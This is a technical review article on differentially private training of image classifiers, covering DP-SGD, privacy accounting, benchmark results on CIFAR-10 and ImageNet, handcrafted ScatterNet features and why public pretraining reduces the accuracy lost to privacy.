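# Pretrained image backbones and differentially private learning: do better features reduce the cost of privacy?

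## Private training and the accuracy it costs

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much a computation can reveal about any one record in its input. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined it in 2006, and statistical agencies, technology companies and researchers now use it to publish statistics and train machine-learning models on sensitive data. The standard method for neural networks adds random noise at every step of training. This noise protects the people in the training data but makes the network less accurate, and it has often lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by tens of percentage points.

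Private training loses less accuracy when it starts from a network pretrained on a large public image collection, and on some common benchmarks the loss almost disappears. Critics argue that the public images are so similar to the supposedly private benchmark images that the results may not hold for data such as hospital X-rays. Both the benefit of pretraining and this objection can only be understood by comparison with the accuracy of private training without public data.

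### The guarantee

A model trained without privacy protection can reveal its training data. In a membership inference attack, someone who has the model works out whether a particular record was in the training set. Stronger attacks recover the record itself. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada et al., 2022) cites work in which powerful attackers reconstructed training images from a classifier.

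Differential privacy rules out such attacks up to a stated strength. Let $M$ be a randomized training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in a single record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Differentially private training is nearly as likely to produce any given network with or without any one record in the training data. The two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance, $\delta$, for rare outcomes that break this bound. Together, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ make up the privacy budget, and smaller values mean a stronger guarantee. As a rule of thumb, $\delta$ is kept below one divided by the number of training records.

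The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 2,981 at $\varepsilon = 8$. Suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a certain photograph was or was not in the training set, and then sees the trained network. Leaving $\delta$ aside, the attacker can end up at most 73% sure that the photograph was there at $\varepsilon = 1$, and at most 99.97% sure at $\varepsilon = 8$. This bound covers an attacker with unlimited computing power and any amount of side knowledge, and real attacks usually fall well short of it. But the formal guarantee at $\varepsilon = 8$ is weak, and most of the headline results in this field use that value. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024), a review that grew out of a workshop of practitioners, says that many large deployments have also ended up with privacy budgets that give little if any meaningful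 privacy.

The definition also protects a single record, and one person may have several. Cummings and colleagues note that the literature often assumes each person contributes one data point, but in practice people often contribute many. A patient with five scans in the dataset gets a weaker guarantee than a patient with one.

Two properties make the definition usable for training. The first is post-processing: no computation on a private output can weaken the guarantee, so the owner of a privately trained network can publish it and let others build on it. The second is composition, which means that the privacy losses of successive private computations add up. Two procedures with parameters $(\varepsilon_1, \delta_1)$ and $(\varepsilon_2, \delta_2)$ together satisfy at worst $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2, \delta_1 + \delta_2)$. Most of the difficulty comes from composition, because training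 takes thousands of steps.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a batch of examples, computes the direction to move the weights to reduce the error on that batch (the gradient), and takes a small step that way. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) brought a private version, DP-SGD, to deep networks. DP-SGD works as follows.

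1. Sample a batch. Each of the $N$ training records enters with probability $q = B/N$, independently of the others, so that $B$ is the expected batch size.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length $C$ down to length $C$, and leave shorter ones alone.
4. Average the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the average, with standard deviation $\sigma C / B$.
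6. Move the weights by the noisy average times the learning rate.

In symbols, let $g_i$ be the gradient for record $i$, $\bar g_i$ the same gradient after clipping, $\eta$ the learning rate and $z$ a vector of standard normal draws, one per weight. The weights then move from $w$ to $w_{\text{new}}$:

$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\big(1,\; C / \lVert g_i \rVert\big), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \cdot \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \bar g_i + \sigma C z}{B} .$$

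Clipping ensures that adding or removing one record changes the sum of the gradients by at most $C$, so noise on the scale of $\sigma C$ is enough to hide the change. Clipping also biases the direction of the step. A larger $C$ reduces this bias but requires more noise. De and colleagues set $C = 1$ throughout and observe that quite small values of $C$ tend to work about equally well once the learning rate is adjusted, which suggests that the noise does more damage than the bias.

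The noise also grows with the network. Each weight gets its own draw, so the length of the whole noise vector rises with the square root of the number of weights, while the average of the clipped gradients can never be longer than $C$. With 25 million weights (roughly the size of a standard ResNet-50), $\sigma = 2.5$ and a batch of 32,768, the noise vector has a length of about $0.38C$ at every step. The average is usually much shorter than $C$ because it combines thousands of gradients that point in different directions, so the noise can easily be longer than the average. For years, many researchers thought DP-SGD was unsuited to large networks for this reason.

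Step 2 rules out batch normalization, which most image networks relied on. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance over the whole batch, so the gradient for one image depends on every other image in the batch. Removing a single record therefore changes all the other gradients too, and clipping no longer caps that record's influence at $C$. Private training usually uses group normalization instead, which computes means and variances within a single image.

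### How training uses up the budget

Each training step releases a noisy gradient, which adds to the privacy loss. The total loss depends on the noise level $\sigma$, the sampling rate $q$ and the number of steps $T$. A privacy accountant is a program that computes an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ from these three values and $\delta$. In practice, researchers fix the privacy budget first, then look for the combination of $\sigma$, $q$ and $T$ that gives the best accuracy within it.

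Random sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee considerably because each record is left out of most steps. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) give the standard formula in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*: if a batch contains a fraction $q$ of the records, a step that is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-private for the batch is $\big(\log(1 + q(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)),\, q\delta\big)$-private for the full dataset. With a batch of 4,096 out of 50,000 images, a step with $\varepsilon = 1$ for the batch has an $\varepsilon$ of only about 0.13 for the dataset. Privacy accountants then combine the steps into a total that grows more slowly than the sum of the per-step values.

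For a rough idea of the total, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, found an approximation that fits on one line. Define a signal-to-noise ratio $r$ by $r^2 = q^2 T / (2\sigma^2)$. Then, as long as $\sigma$ is above about 2,

$$\varepsilon \approx r^2 + 2r\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)} .$$

Their best ImageNet run used a batch of 32,768 out of about 1.28 million images, 18,000 steps and $\sigma = 2.5$. That gives $r \approx 0.97$ and, with $\delta = 8 \times 10^{-7}$, an $\varepsilon$ of about 8.2, close to the accountant's value of 8. By the formula, training for four times as many steps at the same $\varepsilon$ requires twice the noise or half the sampling rate. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 8 to 1 requires reducing $r$ from about 0.95 to 0.13, which takes roughly seven times the noise at a fixed batch size and number of steps.

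It also helps explain why private training favours very large batches. Doubling the batch size $B$ and $\sigma$ together doesn't change the noise in the averaged gradient, $\sigma C/B$, and according to the formula it doesn't change $\varepsilon$ either. Below $\sigma = 2$, however, the formula fails, and the true $\varepsilon$ rises far above the value it gives. Sander and colleagues call this a privacy wall. For a run with a small batch and little noise, doubling both quantities therefore lowers the true $\varepsilon$, but it also doubles the computation.

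Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that a tighter accountant lowers the reported privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, even if the training run is identical, so some apparent progress may come only from the accounting. De and colleagues state that their $\varepsilon$ does not cover tuning, the many trial runs on the same private data used to choose the learning rate and noise level, so a hospital that did the same would leak somewhat more than its stated $\varepsilon$ implies.

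### Backbones, benchmarks and the privacy penalty

An image classifier has a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer, which turns the features into a score for each class. In a linear probe, the backbone is pretrained on public images and frozen, and only the final layer is trained on the private data. Full fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained weights but trains every layer on the private data. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses no public data.

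ResNet-50 and the vision transformer (ViT) are common backbones. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network of 50 layers, with shortcuts that carry a signal past groups of layers. A ViT cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. The two main benchmarks are CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ships, cats and dogs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

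The privacy penalty is the accuracy of a model trained without DP minus the accuracy of the same model, from the same starting weights, trained with DP. Private accuracy can rise without the penalty shrinking. If a new architecture raises private accuracy from 60% to 70% and non-private accuracy from 80% to 90%, the penalty is still 20 points. The penalty can also be small because the model is not very accurate even without privacy. De and colleagues quote figures for a model built on handcrafted features that scores 69.3% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 3$ and only about 71% without privacy, a penalty of about two points.

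The accuracy penalty depends on the baseline, which papers do not always choose carefully. Abadi and colleagues reached 73% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$ by retraining only the upper layers of a small network whose convolutional layers had been trained on other, public images. The same procedure without noise reached about 80%, and this 7-point gap isolates the effect of noise and clipping. The gap would be 13 points against the same architecture trained in full without privacy (86%) and about 23 against the best network of the day (about 96.5%), but both of these comparisons include differences other than noise and clipping.

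### CIFAR-10 from scratch

The modern baseline comes from De and colleagues, who went against the prevailing view and trained large standard networks. Their Wide-ResNets (ResNets with more channels per layer) reached 56.8% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$, 65.9% at $\varepsilon = 2$, 73.5% at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 81.4% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The previous best near $\varepsilon = 8$ had been 71.7%. Without privacy the 40-layer version gets over 95%, so the penalty is around 14 points at $\varepsilon = 8$ and close to 40 at $\varepsilon = 1$. (These are approximate, since the non-private figure is for the original network with batch normalization.)

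They got there with a series of changes to the training recipe, none of which touches the privacy guarantee. On images held out from the training set, at $\varepsilon = 8$, accuracy rose like this as they added one change after another:

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 40-layer Wide-ResNet, batch normalization removed | 50.8% |
| Add group normalization | 66.3% |
| Raise the batch size from 256 to 4,096 | 70.0% |
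| Standardize the convolutional weights | 71.2% |
| Use 16 augmented copies of each image | 78.4% |
| Average the weights over the course of training | 79.7% |

Augmentation, which is routine in ordinary training, means training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of each image. The usual method of using one random copy per image made the private networks less accurate, probably because it adds randomness to gradients that are already noisy. De and colleagues instead computed gradients for 16 copies of each image and averaged them before clipping. Each image still contributes a single clipped gradient, so the extra copies require more computation but don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

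At the end of this sequence, accuracy was 81.5% on the training images and 79.7% on held-out images. A non-private network of this size can fit its training set almost perfectly, so the private network is failing to fit the training data rather than fitting it and generalizing poorly.

Later work improved accuracy mostly at small privacy budgets. *Equivariant Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2023) used smaller networks than De's, which need fewer weights because they reuse each filter across rotations and reflections. At $\varepsilon = 2$, they beat the earlier record by 9.2 percentage points. *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes* (Tang and colleagues, 2023) raised the best accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ from 60.6% to 72.3%. Its networks were first trained on synthetic images from random processes, so their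 starting weights were not random, but no real photographs were used in this step.

Another line of work keeps the network unchanged and reduces the noise in the gradients. The true gradient changes fairly slowly between steps, while the noise is drawn afresh each time, so a filter that combines past steps can remove some of the noise. Because this filtering is post-processing, it does not weaken the privacy guarantee. Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *DiSK*, used a simplified Kalman filter to raise a five-layer network's accuracy from 63% to 75% at $\varepsilon = 8$. Dm, Do and colleagues (2026), in *FIBER*, refined the filter and corrected how the optimizer accounts for the remaining noise, and they report about 70.8% at $\varepsilon = 1$ with a similar small network. Like Zhang and colleagues, they chose their CIFAR-10 settings on the test set, so that figure is probably a little high.

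Rao and colleagues report the highest accuracy, 88.17% at $\varepsilon = 4$, and 82.96% at $\varepsilon = 1$, both from scratch, but these results are not directly comparable with those of DP-SGD, which protects image and label together. Their method randomizes the network's output probabilities instead of its gradients, and it protects only the images, treating the labels as public. That may suit some applications, but for a medical image the label is often the diagnosis. Their definition of privacy is also stated only for the randomized output vector, although the weight update depends on the image's internal activations as well.

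### ImageNet from scratch

ImageNet is harder, and for a long time nobody had a usable private result on it. In *Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy*, Kurakin and colleagues (2022) described their work as a first attempt and warned that naive DP-SGD typically gives either an accuracy of a few percent or an $\varepsilon$ too high to be meaningful. De and colleagues report that Kurakin's ResNet-18, trained from scratch, reached 6.9% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 13.2$. A few months later, De and colleagues applied their own CIFAR-10 recipe to a ResNet-50 variant without batch normalization and reached 32.4% at $\varepsilon = 8$.

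Sander and colleagues then got 39.2% from the same architecture at the same budget. Their main contribution was a way to tune with little compute. They shrank the batch and the noise together, searched for good settings at this smaller scale, and then ran the full-size training once. Their record stood for several years. Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers (2025) came close with much less tuning in *DP-MicroAdam*, using an optimizer that updates only the largest gradient coordinates. They still cited 39.2% as the best result in November 2025. Dm and colleagues reached 44% in May 2026.

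| Work | Network | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues (2022) | ResNet-18 | 13.2 | 6.9% |
| De and colleagues (2022) | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 | 32.4% |
| Sander and colleagues (2022) | NF-ResNet-50 | 8 | 39.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | ViT-small | 8 | 36.9% |
| Hudişteanu and colleagues (2025) | Wide-ResNet-16-4 | 8 | 38.1% |
| Dm and colleagues (2026) | ViT-small | 8 | 44% |

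Small differences between the rows mean little, because reported results for the same method vary. Sander and colleagues got 30.2% when they reran De's recipe, while Zhang and colleagues give 33.56% for it. The jump to 44% is larger than that difference, but it appears to come from a single training run.

An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without privacy reaches about 76% accuracy. Sander and colleagues reached 39.2%, about 37 points lower, with a privacy budget that already gives only a weak formal guarantee. In January 2022, Kurakin and colleagues reached 47.9% at $\varepsilon = 10$, higher than even the 44% result from 2026, with a small ResNet-18 that started from weights trained on Places365, a public collection of scene photographs.

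## The experiments that pointed to better features

Fourteen months before Kurakin and colleagues tried their Places365 weights, Tramèr and Boneh argued in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) that DP-SGD does badly on images mainly because the network has to learn its features from noisy gradients. A network that starts with good features needs to learn much less, so noise reduces its accuracy much less.

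When Tramèr and Boneh wrote, the best accuracy they knew of for private training on CIFAR-10 was 66.2%, at the loose privacy budget of ε = 7.53. It came from a small network that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had designed for private training in *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2020). Without privacy, researchers had passed 80% as early as 2012 using linear classifiers and no deep network. That same year, AlexNet, a deep network, won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, after which learned features displaced hand-designed ones. Tramèr and Boneh wrote that private learning had yet to reach its "AlexNet moment", so they went back to hand-designed features and trained privately on top of them.

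### A network with nothing to learn

Their feature extractor was a scattering network, or ScatterNet, which is a fixed cascade of wavelet filters. A wavelet is a short ripple with a certain width and direction, and it responds strongly where the image has an edge or stripe to match. Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre (2013), in *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering*, built a two-layer version that "involves no learning". Oyallon and Mallat developed it further in *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014). For an image $x$, the features are

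$$S(x) = A\,\big|\,W_2\,|W_1 x|\,\big| .$$

$W_1$ filters the image with wavelets at two scales and eight angles. The bars denote the magnitude of each response, which keeps the strength of a ripple but not its exact position. $W_2$ filters the resulting maps again to detect arrangements of edges, such as corners and textures. $A$ averages over small patches and keeps one value per 4-by-4 pixel block, so the features barely change when the object shifts or rotates slightly.

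Each colour channel yields 81 maps: one blurred copy of the channel, 16 maps from the first layer and 64 from the second. For a CIFAR-10 image that makes 243 maps of 8 by 8 values, so the 3,072 numbers in the image become 15,552. The ScatterNet rearranges the image into this larger form so that a simple classifier can do more with it.

Other handcrafted methods were more accurate without privacy but less suited to DP-SGD. The 2012 classifiers used a dictionary of typical image patches, built from the images in several steps, and each step would have had to be made private. Tramèr and Boneh also considered a classifier on random features, but it used more than 10 million of them and performed poorly with the noise.

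The ScatterNet uses none of the privacy budget. Its filters do not depend on the training data, and it processes each image separately, so removing one image from the training set leaves the features of the others unchanged. Two datasets that differ in one image therefore produce feature sets that differ in one record, and DP-SGD gives those records the same guarantee it would give the pixels. The same reasoning applies to a frozen backbone, as long as its weights do not depend on the private images.

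Some kinds of preprocessing use up privacy budget. Scattering features vary widely in size from one map to another, and a classifier trains slowly on them unless they are rescaled first. Group normalization rescales them within a single image, so it uses no privacy budget. The alternative, which Tramèr and Boneh call data normalization, uses the mean and variance of each map over the whole training set, so every image affects the features of every other. They therefore clipped each image's contribution to these statistics, added Gaussian noise and included the privacy loss in ε.

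On CIFAR-10, data normalization improved accuracy enough to justify the privacy budget it used. After 20 passes through the data without privacy, a linear model reached 58.0% on raw scattering features, 67.8% with group normalization and 70.7% with data normalization. Mokhtari and colleagues later trained a small network privately on scattering features at ε = 3 and got 68.3% with data normalization, compared with 55.2% without any normalization.

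### Handcrafted features against end-to-end training

Tramèr and Boneh compared three models: a linear classifier on scattering features, a small convolutional network on the same features, and the network of Papernot and colleagues, trained end to end from pixels. All three used ordinary DP-SGD with a clipping length of 0.1. For each model, they ran a grid search over batch sizes, learning rates and training lengths, as well as ways of normalizing the scattering features. The CIFAR-10 results below are each averaged over five runs.

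| Model | Trainable weights | Accuracy at ε = 3 | Accuracy without privacy | Privacy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, on ScatterNet | 155,000 | 67.0% | 71.1% | 4.1 points |
| Small network, on ScatterNet | 187,000 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points |
| End-to-end network | 551,000 | 59.2% | 80.0% | 20.8 points |

Without privacy the end-to-end network wins by 6 points or more. At ε = 3 it comes last, about 8 points behind a linear model. (The 71% that De and colleagues set beside the 69.3% is the linear model's figure. The small network's own penalty is 4.5 points, not the two points or so that their pairing suggests.)

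The linear model also reached the old record of 66.2% with a privacy budget of ε = 2.6 instead of 7.53, which tightens the bound on the probability ratio by a factor of about 130. Handcrafted features also gave higher accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (98.7% against 98.1%), and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes (89.7% against about 86%). These gaps were smaller because all the models do well on these easy datasets.

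The linear model was also much less sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10, its worst configuration in the grid scored 59.5%, slightly above the end-to-end network's best of 59.2%. This comparison is a bit fragile, since a smaller end-to-end network, which they trained for another purpose, averaged 60.7%. The medians show the difference more reliably, at 65.4% for the linear model and 52.5% for the end-to-end network. Their ε, like almost everyone's, leaves out the privacy lost to tuning. A model that works with nearly any settings therefore has an advantage that the accuracy figures don't show, because a data owner could skip most of the trial runs.

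Handcrafted features did not keep their lead for long. In 2022 De and colleagues got 70.7% at ε = 3 from a Wide-ResNet trained from scratch, against 69.3% for the ScatterNet model. At smaller budgets they were still behind the ScatterNet model, which reached 67.2% at ε = 2 and 60.3% at ε = 1. They think the ScatterNet model wins at small budgets because it gets good results from few updates, and that it loses at larger ones because its ceiling is low. Equivariant networks then edged past it at ε = 1 with 60.6%. Mokhtari and colleagues reran the small ScatterNet network at ε = 3 with most of De's improvements added, and it stayed at about 69%, so better training technique did little to raise it. (They also found it competitive on chest X-rays.)

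### Why the features helped

Large networks often do poorly under differential privacy, and their size seemed the obvious cause because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight. *Scalable Differential Privacy With Sparse Network Finetuning* (Luo et al., 2021) gives this explanation.

Tramèr and Boneh's results don't fit that explanation well. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the linear ScatterNet model has about 40,000 weights and the end-to-end network about 26,000, yet the linear model is more accurate. On CIFAR-10 the end-to-end network is larger, so they cut it to 168,000 weights, close to the linear model's 155,000. The smaller network averaged 60.7%, which closed 1.5 points of a gap of nearly 8.

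The next experiments tested how fast the models learn. The best learning rate for DP-SGD was about ten times lower than the best rate for the same training without noise. A low learning rate means small steps, and the noise mostly cancels out over many small steps. With large steps, a few random errors can move the weights far from where they should be.

The researchers trained each of the three CIFAR-10 models four times, with and without noise at a low learning rate (0.25) and a high one (4). All runs used clipping, so the two runs at each learning rate differed only in noise. Each run made 60 passes through the training data in batches of 512, or about 5,900 steps.

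At the high learning rate, all three models learned quickly without noise, but adding noise ruined their accuracy. At the low rate, noise made almost no difference to the learning curves of any of the three models. The two ScatterNet models improved much faster than the end-to-end network at this rate, even without noise. The results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern.

So most of the noise's harm to the end-to-end network is indirect. The noise makes small steps necessary, and the privacy budget limits their number, so training ends before the network has learned its features. This also agrees with the later finding by De and colleagues that their private networks failed to fit even their training images. A classifier on good features has less to learn, so small steps are enough.

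The comparison between models is less controlled than the one between noisy and noiseless runs, because the network on scattering features has three layers and the end-to-end network has eight, and a shallower network tends to train faster whatever its input. Tang and colleagues later kept the architecture fixed and changed only the starting weights. Weights pretrained on synthetic images added 2.7 points without noise and 12.5 points at ε = 1. Good starting weights help much more when the training steps have to be small and few, and theorists have since explained why more formally.

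### Ten times the private data

If too few training steps limit the end-to-end network, a larger training set should help, because each image enters a smaller share of the batches. In the approximation given earlier, ε depends on $q^2T/\sigma^2$, where $q$ is the sampling rate. With eleven times as many images and the same batch size, $q$ falls by a factor of eleven. The same ε then allows 121 times as many steps at the same noise, or far less noise over the same number of steps.

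Tramèr and Boneh tested this with 500,000 extra images from Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They trained all three models at ε = 3 on sets of 10,000 to 550,000 images. The end-to-end network needed roughly ten times the original 50,000 images to outperform the models on handcrafted features.

That factor of ten is approximate. At the largest dataset sizes, the end-to-end network did best with the longest training run tested, about 730 steps of 8,192 images, so an even longer run might have needed less data. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labeled the extra images, which makes the records depend on one another, so the stated guarantee slightly overstates the privacy. The figure also reflects the methods of 2020. De and colleagues later beat the same handcrafted features at ε = 3 with the original 50,000 images and a better training recipe, but they used much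 more computation.

Private training from scratch still needed a lot of data. The blog post *Differentially private deep learning can be effective with self-supervised models* reports a typical CIFAR-10 accuracy of around 70% at ε = 3, and attributes this partly to the demand for data, since a private network has to learn even its edge detectors from the private images. A company that trains on data from millions of phones may be able to collect ten times as much, but a hospital with a few thousand scans of a rare disease can't.

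### Features from public images

The other way to improve on handcrafted features was to learn better ones from images that need no privacy protection. Tramèr and Boneh froze two pretrained networks and trained a linear probe on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD at ε = 2, a tighter privacy budget than in their other experiments.

The first backbone was a ResNeXt-29, a relative of ResNet, trained on the labelled images of CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format as CIFAR-10 but 100 different classes. The probe reached 80.0% accuracy with privacy and about 84% without it.

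The second was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels, using a method called SimCLR. SimCLR makes two randomly cropped and recoloured copies of each image and trains the network to give those two copies similar features and copies of other images different ones. On these features, the probe reached 92.7% with privacy and about 95% without it, a difference of a little over 2 points.

Abadi and colleagues had already tried transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 in 2016, and Papernot and colleagues had reported a better result in *Making the Shoe Fit*, another 2020 paper. The table compares all four results at ε = 2.

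| Features | Accuracy at ε = 2 | Accuracy without privacy | Privacy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Abadi and colleagues | 67% | about 80% | about 13 points |
| CIFAR-100, Papernot and colleagues | 72% | about 75% | about 3 points |
| CIFAR-100, Tramèr and Boneh | 80.0% | about 84% | about 4 points |
| Unlabelled ImageNet, Tramèr and Boneh | 92.7% | about 95% | about 2 points |

Tramèr and Boneh credit their improvement over earlier work mainly to a better source network. This is plausible for the comparison with Papernot and colleagues. Accuracy without privacy rose by 9 points and private accuracy by 8, so the better network improved both and left the accuracy lost to privacy about the same. The source network explains less of the improvement over Abadi and colleagues, whose accuracy without privacy was only about 4 points lower but whose private accuracy was 13 points lower. Abadi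 and colleagues retrained the final layer and one or two wide layers below it, somewhere between 150,000 and a million weights in total, while the linear probe on ResNeXt features has about 10,000. Their training settings and privacy accounting were also different.

A linear model on handcrafted ScatterNet features lost only 4.1 points of accuracy to privacy at ε = 3. Replacing those features with ImageNet features raised private accuracy by almost 26 points, at a tighter privacy budget, but accuracy without privacy also rose by about 24 points. Public pretraining therefore mainly raised the accuracy that fixed features could reach, with or without privacy. The large drop in the privacy penalty, from 20.8 points to about 4, had come earlier, with the move from end-to-end training to a simple model on fixed features, and handcrafted features were enough for that. *Self-Supervised Pretraining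 for Differentially Private Learning* (2022) also found learned features more effective than ScatterNet features under differential privacy.

For an accurate model, a small penalty in percentage points can also be a large relative increase in errors. With ImageNet features, the probe makes about 5 mistakes per 100 images without privacy and 7.3 with it, an increase of nearly half. The linear ScatterNet model goes from 28.9 to 33.0, an increase of about a seventh.

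These experiments do not show which property of the public features matters most. The SimCLR network differs from the ResNeXt in architecture, training method, number of features (4,096 instead of 1,024), and the number and resolution of its training images. ImageNet also contains the classes of CIFAR-10, as critics later complained, and CIFAR-100 comes from the same web collection as CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh ran no experiment that changed only the backbone and kept the public images fixed. They also left both backbones frozen, so they could not tell whether privately training the whole network would have done better.

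## Why noise does less harm when the features are good

Pretraining helps private training much more than it helps ordinary training. In *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023) cite a language task, turning table entries into sentences, in which starting from pretrained GPT-2 raised the score by 3.7 points without privacy and by 38.9 points at ε = 8. Tang and colleagues found that synthetic pretraining for image models also helped private training much more than ordinary training.

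Tramèr and Boneh found part of the reason. Noise forces training to take small steps, the privacy budget limits how many steps it can take, and good features leave less to learn. This doesn't explain why a pretrained network with tens of millions of weights loses little accuracy even when noise is added to every one of them. Since 2022, several groups have proposed explanations, but the groups disagree about what the noise damages.

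### The length of the noise

The simplest explanation is that fewer weights need training. In DP-SGD, the noise vector has a length of about $\sigma C\sqrt{p}/B$, where $p$ is the number of trainable weights. With a noise multiplier $\sigma$ of 3, a clipping length $C$ of 1 and a batch size $B$ of 4,096, this length is about 0.06 for a final layer that scores ten classes from 640 features (6,400 weights) and about 4.4 for a large Wide-ResNet (about 36.5 million weights).

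| Trained part | Weights | Length of the noise vector | Noise along any one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 6,400 | 0.06 | 0.0007 |
| Whole network | 36.5 million | 4.4 | 0.0007 |

The averaged clipped gradient has length at most 1. The noise can be much shorter than this gradient on the final layer, but it is at least four times as long on the whole network.

In worst-case theory, too, the harm from noise can grow with the number of weights, $p$. For convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global one, the error that privacy adds can grow as $\sqrt{p}/(n\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of training records. A model with four times the weights would then need twice the data to keep that error the same at a given $\varepsilon$.

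The last column of the table shows why the length of the noise vector is a poor measure of the harm it does. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The noise along the gradient is equally small in both cases. Nearly all of the extra noise moves the weights perpendicular to the gradient, and it does damage only if the loss changes when they move that way.

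Experiments also show that the harm from noise doesn't depend only on the number of weights being trained. When trained from scratch, the 40-layer Wide-ResNet of De and colleagues beat their 16-layer one at every ε from 2 to 8 (81.4% against 79.5% at ε = 8), though the smaller network was slightly ahead at ε = 1. If only the number of weights mattered, training just the last layer of a pretrained network would always beat training every layer. *Fine-Tuning with Differential Privacy Necessitates an Additional Hyperparameter Search* (2022) reports that De and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results by tuning every layer, and their best ImageNet results by tuning only the last.

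### Few directions matter

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, replaced the number of weights with a measure of how many directions the gradients use. For each number $k$, choose $k$ fixed directions and remove them from every gradient of the loss. Let $G_k$ be a bound on the length of what remains, at any setting of the weights. $G_0$ then bounds the full gradient. If the remainder shrinks fast enough, with $G_k \le G_0 k^{-c}$ for some $c$ above ½, DP-SGD ends up above the lowest possible training loss by at most about

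$$G_0 D \left(\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{2c/(1+2c)},$$

where $D$ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. The number of weights no longer appears in the error, although it still affects the training time, since the proof needs more steps for larger models. A pretrained start could also help by making $D$ smaller. The proof covers only convex losses, so it applies to a linear probe but not to a deep network.

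To test whether real gradients behave this way, Li and colleagues privately fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews at ε = 8. They trained about 7 million weights and reached roughly 90% accuracy, against 92% without privacy. They recorded the averaged gradients over 2,000 steps, before adding noise, and found the 100 directions in which these gradients varied most. They then trained again, keeping only the part of each gradient that lay in those directions but still adding noise to all 7 million weights. This second run matched the original accuracy.

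This is good evidence that noise in millions of other directions did little harm. The evidence that the theorem's condition holds is weaker. The strength of the $k$-th direction fell roughly as $k^{-0.6}$, and if that trend continues, the remainder after removing $k$ directions shrinks only as about $k^{-0.1}$, much more slowly than the theorem requires. Li and colleagues say they have not fully validated the condition.

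The model in this experiment also kept its pretrained output layer, because the task was rephrased as filling in a missing word. Most image classifiers need a new final layer. With a randomly initialized output layer, training in the top 100 directions became unreliable. Some runs reached about 90% accuracy, while others stayed near 50%, which is chance. Earlier researchers had also found that the gradients of convolutional image networks settle into a few directions during ordinary training, so concentrated gradients alone can't distinguish a pretrained network from one trained from scratch.

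Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, found a quantity that does separate them, at least in their tests. They estimated how much one step lowers the loss, given the slope and curvature at the current weights. Let $G$ be the true gradient, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian), $\Sigma$ the spread of the gradients across examples, and $c$ the average factor by which clipping rescales a gradient. With the best learning rate and a clipping length of 1, the improvement per example is about

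$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\lVert G\rVert^4}{B\,G^{\top}HG+\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)+\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/(Bc^2)} .$$

The first two terms of the denominator also appear in ordinary SGD. Privacy adds the third, which Bu and colleagues call the decelerator. It contains $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, the sum of the curvatures over all directions. A direction in which the loss is flat adds nothing to this sum, so noise there does no harm, however many such directions the network has.

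When ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer, was trained on CIFAR-100 from pretrained weights, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ fell quickly, and the decelerator fell with it. When the model was trained from scratch, the decelerator rose to a high value within five passes through the data and stayed there until about the fortieth, so noise slowed much of the training.

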